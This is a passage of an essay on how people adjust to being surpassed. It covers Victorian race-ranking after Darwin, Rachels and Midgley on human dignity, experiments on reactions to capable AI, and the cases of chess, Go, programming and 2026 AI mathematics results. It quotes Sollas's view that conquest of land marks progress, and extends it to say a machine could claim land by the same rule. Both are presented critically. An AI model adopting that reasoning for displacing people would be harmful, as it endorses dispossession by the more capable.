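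Ranking the races could make descent from apes much less humbling for a white European, because he could believe that he had evolved further from them than anyone else. It would be hard to prove that anyone ranked the races for comfort, since Europeans had done so before Darwin. Still, the ranking let them accept that they were animals while continuing to believe they were superior to other people.

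The geologist William Sollas took this to its conclusion in *Ancient Hunters* (1911). He wrote that justice belongs to the strong, and that each time a newcomer had dispossessed a people of its land, it had marked "an upward step in the intellectual progress of mankind". He thought a race's claim to land came from its power to use it. Arthur Keith, an anatomist, likened the extermination of the Neanderthals to what was happening to the native peoples of Australia and North America. Bowler points out that neither man relied on Darwin's mechanism. Sollas ridiculed the idea of natural selection acting on individuals, although he readily invoked it between races.

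Sollas presumably never imagined that his rule could count against him, but by that rule a machine that could use the land better than he could would have as good a claim to it as he gave the colonists. People who now judge one another by intelligence are in a similar position. Someone a machine has overtaken might take comfort in ranking above those it overtook sooner, but they would be endorsing the standard by which the machine outranks everyone.

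### Dignity without its supports

The philosopher James Rachels asked in *Created from Animals* (1990) what Darwin's discovery implies for morality. The traditional doctrine of human dignity holds that every human life is sacred and that animals exist for people to use. Rachels thought this doctrine rested on the beliefs that God made humans in his image and that only humans are rational.

Darwin weakened the belief that humans are made in God's image by explaining, without a designer, the fitness of living things that people had taken as evidence of God's purposes. Someone can still believe that God guided evolution to produce creatures in his image, but nothing in the biology requires it. Darwin weakened the belief that only humans can reason by finding the beginnings of reason in other animals. Late in life he tested the intelligence of earthworms, which drag leaves into their burrows.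 When he gave them paper triangles, they mostly pulled these in by a narrow corner, which is the easiest way. If reason comes in degrees, it can't mark an absolute line between humans and everything else.

Rachels argued that this undermines the reasons for believing in human dignity but does not refute the belief. A fact about ancestors can't contradict a statement about what people deserve, so a person can consistently accept both. But he thought that people hold moral beliefs for reasons, and that when those reasons fail, they should find new ones or give up the belief. Similarly, if the only witness against a prisoner turns out to have been abroad on the night of the crime, that doesn't prove the prisoner innocent, but the court no longer has grounds to hold him.

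In place of the old doctrine, Rachels proposed "moral individualism", the view that how we may treat individuals depends on their own characteristics and not on the group they belong to. A doctor rightly gives penicillin to a patient with an infection and not to one with a broken arm, because that difference matters to the treatment. Likewise, anyone who would experiment on a chimpanzee but not on a human has to justify this by some difference other than species. Rachels accepted that this view gives animals more protection and gives human life as such no special sanctity, and he used it to defend euthanasia in some cases.

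The British philosopher Mary Midgley had already given one possible reply. She agreed that people are animals, and in *Beast and Man* (1978) she argued that they do not need a gulf between themselves and other species, since human reason grew out of the feelings and social habits of a particular kind of animal. But in *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983) she denied that species is as irrelevant as race. She argued that knowing people's race doesn't help you treat them well, but knowing an animal's species helps a great deal. Bringing up a chimpanzee alone in a human household, for example, harms it even if the family treats it as an equal. She also thought that caring more for one's own species is natural in a social animal, much like caring more for one's own children, and that it neither depends on a claim to superiority nor justifies cruelty.

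Rachels could answer that a mother's bond explains why she feeds her own child first but doesn't show that the child is worth more than the neighbour's. That seems right to me as a point about worth, which is what the old doctrine was about. Midgley's reply works better as an account of how people can stop believing in a gulf between humans and other animals and still live decently with one another. Huxley had made a similar point in 1863 when he asked whether a mother's love is vile because a hen shows it.

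If Rachels is right, unique rationality stopped supporting human dignity in the nineteenth century, so a reasoning machine can take away only the consolation that people still have far more reason than anything else. His individualism would also require people to consider what a particular machine is like before deciding what they owe it. Midgley bases loyalty among people on the life they share as animals who are born, raise children and depend on each other. A machine doesn't share that life, however clever it is, so her view would need little revision.

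### Copernicus, Darwin and the machines

Astronomers took several generations to accept Copernicus's theory, but naturalists accepted evolution much faster. Larson reports that Numbers studied the naturalists in the American National Academy of Sciences and concluded that nearly all of them had accepted evolution or died by the mid-1870s, some fifteen years after *Origin*. The public was far slower to accept human evolution, and in some countries a large minority still rejects it.

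People could take so long to accept evolution because nothing forced them to hurry. Someone who denies that humans evolved can farm, vote and raise a family as before. But a translator who denies that a program translates well will still lose her clients if they disagree with her. Machines also keep improving, while the facts that Copernicus and Darwin described stayed the same, so an opinion about machines that was sensible two years ago may be wrong today.

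Copernicus mainly troubled astronomers and theologians, while Darwin reached newspaper readers, clergymen and eventually school boards. But Darwin's theory did not threaten most people's livelihoods. The people harmed most were those whom others ranked as the lowest humans, and they suffered because of how others adjusted to the theory, whatever their own views of it. How machines affect people will depend largely on what work those people do and who owns the machines. What happened after Darwin is a reason to watch how the winners justify their position as well as how the losers feel.

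Astronomy and biology changed what people believed about themselves but did not bring a new agent into the world. Chimpanzees behaved the same after Darwin published *The Descent of Man* in 1871 as they had before, and nobody had to negotiate with them or work for them. If people coped well with Darwin, they coped with a change in belief. That is some reason to expect them to cope with what they learn about themselves from intelligent machines, but hardly any reason to expect them to cope with what the machines do.

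The Victorians' favourite way to accept evolution was to put themselves at the end of it, and that comfort is also harder to reuse. Houle still treats evolution as an ascent and hopes for a further step, but this time something other than humans may reach it. People can still feel proud if they think of the machines as their descendants, as Butler half suggested in 1863. Parents often take pleasure in children who surpass them, but it helps that they raised those children, and most people will have had no part in making the machines.

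## How people react in experiments to machines that match or beat them

Psychologists can measure people's immediate reactions to capable machines, which nobody did for the ideas of Copernicus or Darwin. They can tell one group about such a machine, tell a similar group about something else, and compare the two. If they assign people to the groups at random, any difference comes from the machine or from chance, and chance is an unlikely explanation when the groups are large. But most of these experiments last only minutes, and in many of them participants get only a description or a picture of the machine.

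Researchers in this field borrow two terms from the American psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan, who studied prejudice. A realistic threat is a perceived threat to a group's jobs, resources, safety or power, and a symbolic threat is a perceived threat to its identity or distinctiveness. A man who worries that immigrants will take his job feels a realistic threat, and if he worries that his town will lose its character, he feels a symbolic one.

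When the newcomers are machines, symbolic and realistic threat correspond roughly to what Freud meant by a blow and what Kulveit and colleagues fear, respectively. People who never based their self-worth on intelligence should feel little symbolic threat from a clever machine. If people simply get used to machines, both kinds of threat should fade.

Psychologists often compare results by dividing the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. They usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The difference in height between men and women is between 1.5 and 2 on this scale.

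### Copies and rivals

The older experiments used robots. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) compared reactions to robots that seemed to act on their own with reactions to robots under human control. People saw the autonomous robots as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety, and also to human identity and uniqueness. They also became more opposed to research on robots. Because both kinds of threat rose together, the result fits injured pride and fear of losing power equally well. An experiment with a machine like the one Turing imagined, which humbles people who can still switch it off, would better separate the two explanations.

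In *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) showed people pictures of three kinds of robot: mechanical ones that look nothing like a person, two-legged ones with a roughly human shape, and androids that could pass for human. People thought the androids blurred the line between humans and machines most, which explained why they expected androids to do humans more harm. Their reactions depended on how human the robot looked, not how much of a mind they thought it had. Other researchers later ran three similar studies and got the same result.

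Ferrari and colleagues' participants reacted to machines' resemblance to humans, which fits poorly with the view that superior intelligence is what hurts people. The result is closer to Mazlish's idea that people dislike losing the boundary between themselves and machines. It is hard to know what it means for chatbots, which have no face.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) summarises ten studies of people who hold zero-sum beliefs about AI, the view that whatever AI gains, humans lose. These beliefs made people see AI as a greater threat to human identity, and they responded by denying that it was competent and refusing to identify with it. The reaction was stronger when the AI was superior to humans and for tasks that humans and AI share, and weaker for dangerous tasks.

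Cambria and colleagues predicted that people would deny the machine's competence, so this result is the best experimental support for the view that machine intelligence injures pride. But it comes from a short conference poster abstract that gives no sample or effect sizes. The reaction also depended on seeing AI as an opponent, which not everyone does. Someone who thinks a machine's gain is her loss has practical reasons to resist it, apart from any injured pride.

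*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, in which everyone heard the same music but some believed that AI had made it. Those listeners enjoyed it less and felt less emotion. Activity also fell in their parasympathetic nerves, which calm the body, and the researchers took this as a sign of threat. The effects were stronger in people who thought only humans could be creative. This looks like the pattern Turing guessed at, that people who prize thinking would mind thinking machines most. But listeners may also have been less relaxed because they were straining to hear the machine's mistakes. The reviewers warn that the result may not hold for other music or settings.

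### Losing to a machine and losing to a person

People may mind being outdone by a machine less than being outdone by another person. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) examined a similar question about job loss, using 11 surveys and imagined scenarios with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. When people thought about workers at another company being replaced, 67 per cent preferred human replacements to robots, according to Workplace Insight (2019). When they imagined losing their own job, only 40 per cent did.

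Granulo and colleagues found that people expected being replaced by a robot to threaten their sense of themselves less than being replaced by a person, but to threaten their economic future more. If another person takes your job, you may conclude that someone like you is better at it, whereas a robot's success doesn't change your standing among people. Christoph Fuchs suggested in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (2019) that people who lose a job to a robot would need less help with their self-esteem and more help learning new skills.

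This counts against Freud's account and supports the writers who see loss of power as the real danger. But the participants only imagined losing their jobs, and in 2019 many of them probably pictured a robot arm or office software. A translator may feel differently about a program that writes sentences she would have been pleased to write herself.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports 11 experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers showed everyone in an experiment the same piece of work, told half of them that AI had made it and the other half that an ordinary survey participant had, and asked everyone to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do better.

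| What people saw | Confidence if they thought AI made it | Confidence if they thought a person made it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| A pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| A poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| A short story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| A cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| A factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 | none |

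People felt more confident in their own creative ability after seeing creative work that they credited to AI, even when the work was a poem by Robert Frost. They were also more willing to write. After reading a story, 23.5 per cent of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, against 14.5 per cent of the others. Their confidence wasn't always justified. People who had seen a cartoon caption labelled as AI's rated their own captions as funnier than the other group rated theirs, but three judges who didn't know which group had written which found no difference.

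Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison, which also made Nozick's villager lose his pride. People assumed that AI was worse than humans at creative work, so comparing themselves with it was flattering. They thought AI and humans were about equally good at factual writing, and the label made no difference there.

In two further experiments, each with 800 people, Reich and Teeny described some of the AI systems as having more emotional depth or authenticity, and people were then less confident in their own abilities. They reacted the same way to better human authors. People who can revise their opinion of a machine like this aren't simply in denial, as a follower of Freud might say of those who rated Frost's work lower when told a machine wrote it. The result also suggests that the boost to people's confidence will shrink, and might reverse, as AI's reputation for creative work improves.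 None of the experiments in the table used a machine that people thought clearly better than a human, so it is too early to say whether such a machine would hurt more or less than a gifted colleague.

*The New Social Image* (2026) suggests that how a machine behaves matters as well as how able it is. Fifty people watched four videos of an AI colleague that was either competent or incompetent and either waited for instructions or acted on its own initiative. They then rated their self-efficacy, their belief that they could do what a task requires. The average was highest, at 5.79, with a competent AI that waited, so competence alone did no visible harm. It fell to 4.21 when a competent AI took the initiative, and was lowest, at 3.87, with an incompetent AI that kept interfering, which participants found annoying. This small study of imagined colleagues fits Złotowski and colleagues' finding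 about autonomy, and it suggests that people are more concerned about control than about rank.

Some people who use AI seem to take credit for its ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved reasoning problems like those in the entrance test for American law schools. People with access to a language model did better than those without, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points on average. Anders's acquaintance, who hid his hands, had the opposite reaction. The overestimates also give writers such as Rosenberg reason for concern, because someone who thinks she reasoned well has little reason to notice how much of the reasoning the machine did.

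*It's better than me*, a survey of 121 adults published in a journal for student researchers, more directly tested the hypothesis that frequent chatbot users have lower self-esteem about their performance, and found no significant link. This is weak evidence, because a survey of that size can miss a modest effect and people who feel miserable using chatbots may avoid them.

### Changing what counts as human

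The best-known experiments in this field concern what people think a human being is. *The AI Effect* (2023), by Santoro and Monin of Stanford, reported five studies with 5,111 people in all. Participants first rated how capable humans and AI are of 20 things. According to Stanford's business school, they rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for abilities such as using logic or language and large for traits such as having a personality, morality or relationships.

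About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seemed to lack.

In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) studied how people reacted after an AI program defeated a human champion at the board game Go. The defeat made people think less of humanity's rationality and refinement. The researchers expected people to compensate by valuing other human qualities more, a strategy psychologists call social creativity. The French psychologist Gérard Lemaine observed this strategy in the 1960s, when he had groups of children at holiday camps compete to build huts and gave one group poorer materials. That group made a garden around its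 hut and argued that the garden should count. Safranski did much the same for humanity when he conceded chess and mathematics to machines and made a case for living spirit.

Such redefinition can be a defence against injured pride, but it can also be sensible, as when people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. Santoro and Monin's participants may have taken "essential" to mean whatever sets humans apart, and the article about AI gave them something new to compare humans with. People who believe that human worth never rested on intelligence could also say that the article only reminded readers of what they already valued.

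Researchers could separate these explanations by reassuring some participants before they read about AI. In an exercise called self-affirmation, people write about a value that matters to them. Earlier research found that this reduced the job insecurity people feel after exposure to robots. If it also reduced the effect Santoro and Monin found, injured pride would be the likelier cause, because someone who is only updating a definition doesn't need reassurance.

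Researchers should also ask the same people how good the machines are. Someone protecting her pride would probably underrate the machine's logic while praising human personality. If she has adapted, she would probably be able to rate its logic accurately and still value personality. The difference would become clearer if machines came to seem warm and loyal. A defensive person would start praising some other human trait, while someone who really did base her worth on her friendships would have no reason to.

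One experiment on chatbots suggests that people may not react defensively to them. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the psychologist pilyoung reports that people rated their own minds, and how uniquely human the abilities to act and feel are, before and after seeing a language model's answers. Afterwards, they thought these abilities were less uniquely human, but rated their own minds more highly. If people needed to be unique to think well of themselves, those two changes should not have happened together.

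People also behave differently when a machine is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* reports an experiment in which 2,321 people ranked their own qualities for an assessment. Those who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human. The effect was small (a correlation of 0.10) and disappeared when the researchers countered the assumption that AI gives the most weight to analytical qualities. So a person who tells a psychologist that relationships are the essence of being human might still tell a recruitment program that she is extremely logical, because her answer may depend more on who decides whether she gets the job than on what she believes about humanity.

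The clearest support for the view that worth doesn't depend on performance comes from research on sympathy. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants could choose whether a human or an AI would write them a caring response. They chose humans more often, although they rated the AI's responses as better, and showed no sign of denying the machine's ability. Both results appeared in the first study and again, as the researchers had predicted, in the second. The second study's participants were 196 American students, mostly women, with an average age of 19, and they lost nothing by choosing a stranger's note. The choice is harder for Jackelén's frightened patient, who has an assistant beside her and no human available to comfort her.

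### Motivation and meaning

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about people who use AI at work. In an experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did writing tasks like those in their jobs. According to Penn State, those who copied and pasted the AI's answers came away doubting their skills and finding the work less meaningful. These effects were much weaker among those who used it to develop their own ideas. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* also describes a follow-up survey of 270 people.

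The harm seems to have depended on whether people still did something themselves, not on the machine's ability, since both groups had met a machine that writes well. Having nothing to do themselves is the loss that Danaher described, in which human effort no longer makes a difference. People can feel this loss without thinking that the machine has humiliated them.

Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, found a similar loss of meaning and sense of ownership among 408 people who completed tasks with AI. Job satisfaction protected people from some of this loss. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of goals that AI had written for them and were less committed to them. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with low self-efficacy, who are probably also the most likely to ask for help, but confident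 people lost a good deal too. Turing, by contrast, expected the proudest thinkers to suffer most.

The effect can last into the next task. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes experiments in which people worked with AI and then did another task without it. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by about 11 per cent on average, and boredom rose by about 20 per cent. Working alone may have seemed dull by comparison because people had got used to the help, an example of hedonic adaptation.

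*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) has the best sample in this group, with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, chosen to represent each country's population. Participants judged three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half were told that a human professional had written them and half that an AI had. Those told an AI had written them found the task less meaningful by about 0.07 standard deviations, a tiny difference. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a relative fall of about 13 per cent.

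The Dutch participants accounted for most of that fall, so it may not be general. Nikolova and colleagues also mention an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people work harder at a later reading task, though the two studies measured effort differently. Reich and Teeny also found that people were more willing to write a story after reading one attributed to AI. Perhaps people want to show that they can do better when a machine does a job poorly, but not when it seems able to do the job without them. Nikolova and colleagues note in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* that their participants only judged the slogans and never worked with an AI system.

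Studies of people in ordinary jobs find smaller effects. Research by Giuntella and others, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, found no general link between working in an AI-exposed occupation and satisfaction with work or life, though people who used AI directly reported slightly lower well-being. A Finnish study found no relationship between how much people use AI and their job satisfaction. But AI use took up only 5.2 per cent of American working hours in early 2026, which means many of these workers did not yet have much to adjust to.

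### How people treat one another

Competition from machines might bring people together. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this in six studies with 3,312 people, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* In the first, people who worried more about robot workers worried less about human outsiders. In later studies, when the researchers drew attention to robot workers, people became less prejudiced and more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. They also shared wages more equally between groups in an economic game. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to "panhumanism", a sense that all humans belong to one group.

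Other psychologists have found the reverse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes research linking concern about automation to greater hostility to immigration. Jackson and colleagues also found more prejudice towards outsiders in the countries that were automating fastest. According to *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a summary by Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, they think the difference depends on how people picture automation. If people see a robot take a person's place, they may feel solidarity with everyone who could be next. When firms just stop hiring, there are fewer jobs and no robot to blame, so workers blame one another.

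That explanation is plausible, but it makes the hopeful result less useful. AI is more likely to spread through software that quietly removes the need to fill a vacancy than through robots that visibly replace workers. Real automation may therefore not create the condition for solidarity that an experiment creates by getting people to think about robots.

A machine that seems humanlike can also lower people's opinion of other people. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people see a humanlike mind in them. They then judge other people, such as employees they deal with, as closer to the machine's level, and treat them worse. Robots with abilities far beyond any human's had the opposite effect. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes an experiment in which participants who were told that a dancing robot could also see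 infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays thought of people as less mechanical after watching it dance.

This means that a machine might do less harm to human relations if it is clearly unlike people than if it is almost human. But seeing X-rays is not an ability people pride themselves on. A machine that was far better at friendship or argument would exceed people at something they do every day, and the contrast might not be as flattering.

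### Minutes in an experiment, years at work

Reich and Teeny's experiments took between one and three minutes each. Experiments that short can change participants' answers on a rating scale, but not how they live. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of a project on prolonged use, says that little is known about how regular AI use changes people's perceptions of one another.

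First reactions may fade. Noy and Zhang found that access to ChatGPT made people more satisfied with their jobs, but the difference had disappeared two weeks later, according to Nikolova and colleagues. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will eventually become "inured" to advances in AI and stop feeling the need to rethink what being human means. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that European surveys showed growing wariness of machines at work over the years.

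Participants in these experiments also have nothing at stake. Researchers can't ethically take away people's jobs at random, and asking people to imagine losing their jobs, as Granulo and colleagues did, shows only how they expect to feel. Someone who expects to mind being replaced by a robot less than by another person may find, after a year without work, that it makes little difference which one replaced him.

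The machines in these experiments quickly become outdated. Złotowski's robots and the software that Granulo's participants imagined came before people could ask a chatbot for advice about their marriage. A new experiment with the same questions would not be a clean replication, because people in the control group, who read about trees, now use AI too. Cha and colleagues could measure the shock of a famous defeat only because such a defeat still surprised people.

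Few of these experiments put people up against a machine that outperforms them at work they care about. Most change a label, a description or a way of working, and the participants are mostly Americans or Europeans answering online. A three-minute experiment, unlike the German surveys of unemployment, can't show whether people will recover from a loss.

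## What happened in chess, Go, mathematics and programming

Chess players, Go players, programmers and mathematicians have all met machines that beat them at work they care about, or that do much of it for them. Chess players have lived with this since 1997 and Go players since 2016. Programmers have had a few years to adjust, and by the end of 2026 mathematicians had had a few months. For each group we can ask whether people left the field, whether human skill rose or fell, whether income and standing held, and whether people changed their reasons for doing the work. Not every change in these years came from the machines. For example, chess also moved onto the internet, and software firms cut hiring after the pandemic.

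### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had helped the machine in the second game, and he demanded to see its records. A follower of Freud would call this denial, although IBM gave him some cause for suspicion by withholding the records at the time. In *Deep Thinking* (2017) he reviewed the match and concluded that IBM had not cheated. In 2006 his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz, and within a few years a phone could beat a grandmaster.

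People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are idle, and much of the growth followed the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television drama about a chess prodigy. The figures aren't evidence that computers helped chess, but they do show that people won't necessarily lose interest in a game because a machine is unbeatable at it.

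Human play also improved. Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners (2020) compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional games, going back to 1890, with the moves a modern program would choose. Players' moves came closer to the program's over the whole period, and especially quickly in the 1990s, when home computers and chess software spread. The method favours people who train with programs, since they learn to play like one, but programs beat human players, so playing more like a program mostly means playing better.

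Prize money for the world chess championship has not grown. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, far less after inflation. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of the decline than Deep Blue does. Some strong players now make a living by playing online for an audience, which nobody did in 1997.

The best players complain mostly about having to memorise long sequences of opening moves that programs have worked out. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, gave up his world title in 2022, saying he had no motivation to play another match for it. But in 2025 he helped launch a tour in which organisers draw lots for the starting positions of the pieces on the back row, so that players have to think from the first move instead of relying on memorised openings.

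Correspondence chess went differently. Its players have days to consider each move, and its international federation lets them consult programs, a practice it could hardly prevent. Nearly every game in its top events now ends in a draw, and few people outside correspondence chess follow them. Organisers of ordinary tournaments ban the programs and search players for phones.

### Go

Go is a board game from China in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. It has so many possible positions that the methods behind Deep Blue did not work for it. Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move it played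 at move 37 of the second game. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake.

After he lost the third game, Lee told reporters that this was his own defeat and not humanity's. He won the fourth and played professionally for another three and a half years. When he retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art in which players admired one another's originality, and he thought much of that had disappeared since AI arrived. He also had other reasons to retire, as he had been in dispute with the Korean professional association since 2016 and was no longer the country's top player.

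Lee is the best-known example of someone who suffered the hurt that Freud's successors predict, and his remark about being number one sounds like injured pride. His remark about art is closer to what Lear described among the Crow, because he had lost the standard by which he judged a move to be great. Fan Hui, the European champion, reacted quite differently after losing 5–0 to AlphaGo months before Lee's defeat. He became an adviser to DeepMind and played the program repeatedly. According to Wired, his world ranking rose from 633rd to somewhere in the 300s.

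In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human to estimate how good each move was compared with the alternatives. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good.

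This can be true even if Lee was right that originality had gone, because a move that is new in the record of human games may be one the player learned from a program. Professionals now routinely train with such programs. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has led the world rankings for years, is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because he so often plays the move a program would.

Spectators still care which human wins. In January 2025 the final of the LG Cup, one of the main international Go titles, ended in a dispute over where the Chinese player Ke Jie had put the stones he had captured. He refused to continue after a penalty, and the Chinese association rejected the result. The same year the association banned a young professional for eight years for consulting a program on a hidden phone during a national championship. People wouldn't argue over such a rule or punish cheating so severely if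 they thought machines had made human games pointless.

Children's Go schools in South Korea and Japan are in a weaker position. They were losing pupils well before 2016, as birth rates fell and children took up computer games, so it would be unfair to blame AlphaGo for most of the decline. Go programs have probably done more to weaken teachers' authority than to reduce enrolment, since a child can now check a master's advice against a program that grades every move.

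### Programming

Since about 2021, programmers have had tools that write code from a description in ordinary English. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 people in 2025. It found that 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. But 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the tools' answers, while 33 per cent trusted it, and nearly two-thirds did not think AI threatened their job. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

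In a trial published in July 2025, the research group METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a random half of 246 tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to run a similar trial with newer tools, many programmers had adapted to AI so much that they withheld tasks they did not want to do without it.

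Established programmers have mostly stayed, but fewer young people are entering the profession. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) of Stanford found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, since interest rates rose and a hiring boom ended around the same time. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported from official statistics that the number of Americans working as "computer programmers", who mostly write code to someone else's design, had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of "software developers", who also do the designing, had hardly changed.

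Programmers who rely on the tools may also learn less. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to work with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test of understanding afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The assistant saved hardly any time. People who asked it for explanations scored much higher than people who had it write the code. Go players may have improved because they study with a program but have to play without it.

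The change in people's reasons shows most clearly in what programmers write about themselves. In early 2026 Nolan Lawson, a web developer, wrote in *We Mourn Our Craft* that he missed the feeling of shaping code by hand and finding a stubborn bug late at night. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who wrote the widely used database Redis, also loves writing code line by line, but he argued around the same time that building things was what had kept programmers up at night, and that they can now build more. Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its own engineers in 2025. One said he had thought he enjoyed writing code but found that he enjoyed what he got out of it. Another, after 25 years of programming, called it the end of an era, because much of the job's satisfaction had come from feeling competent. Anthropic sells the tool these engineers use, but it published the unhappy answers as well as the happy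 ones.

### The contest and the result

The most likely explanation for the difference between the games and programming is that people value some activities for the contest and others for the result. A chess spectator wants to see two people compete under pressure, so stronger machines don't spoil the game for her. Someone who needs a booking system for a dental practice wants it to work, and has no reason to care whether a person wrote it.

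The distinction between contests and work in which only the right answer matters applies within fields as well as between them. Chess players used to break off long games overnight and analyse the position with helpers, and in that analysis only the right answer mattered. Organisers ended these breaks in the 1990s, largely because computers did the analysis better. Programming also has contests. At the world finals of the main university programming competition in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. The students still received their medals, and universities still enter teams.

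A contest also needs a rule to keep the machine out, and correspondence chess shows what happens without one. Such a rule is harmless in a game, because nobody is worse off when a grandmaster plays a weaker move than Stockfish would. But a hospital would harm its patients if it banned a better diagnostic program to preserve the contest between doctors.

This offers limited comfort. Contests support few people, and only a tiny fraction of those with Chess.com accounts earn anything from the game. The explanation also accounts for players' incomes better than their feelings. The public still wanted to watch Lee Sedol, but he had cared about finding the best move, and being the best human at it wasn't enough for him.

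### What happened in mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians are the hardest group to classify. A proof is a result and the race to find it is a contest, but many mathematicians say their aim is to understand why the result is true.

Machines caught up with mathematicians very fast. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students compete to solve problems with known answers. Within little more than a year, AI systems were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

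Research problems are a better test than exam questions. The mathematician Terence Tao describes one such test in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems that were publicly available in May. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

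On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. In the solution, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI had started on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem.

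On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and chosen the results it thought significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On average, a result took about as much computing power as three hours of using OpenAI's most expensive chatbot.

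Then on 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and many people consider the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a formula that estimates it. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

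### What others had verified by December

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write arguments in steps small enough for a computer to check. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to check that this statement correctly expresses the original problem.

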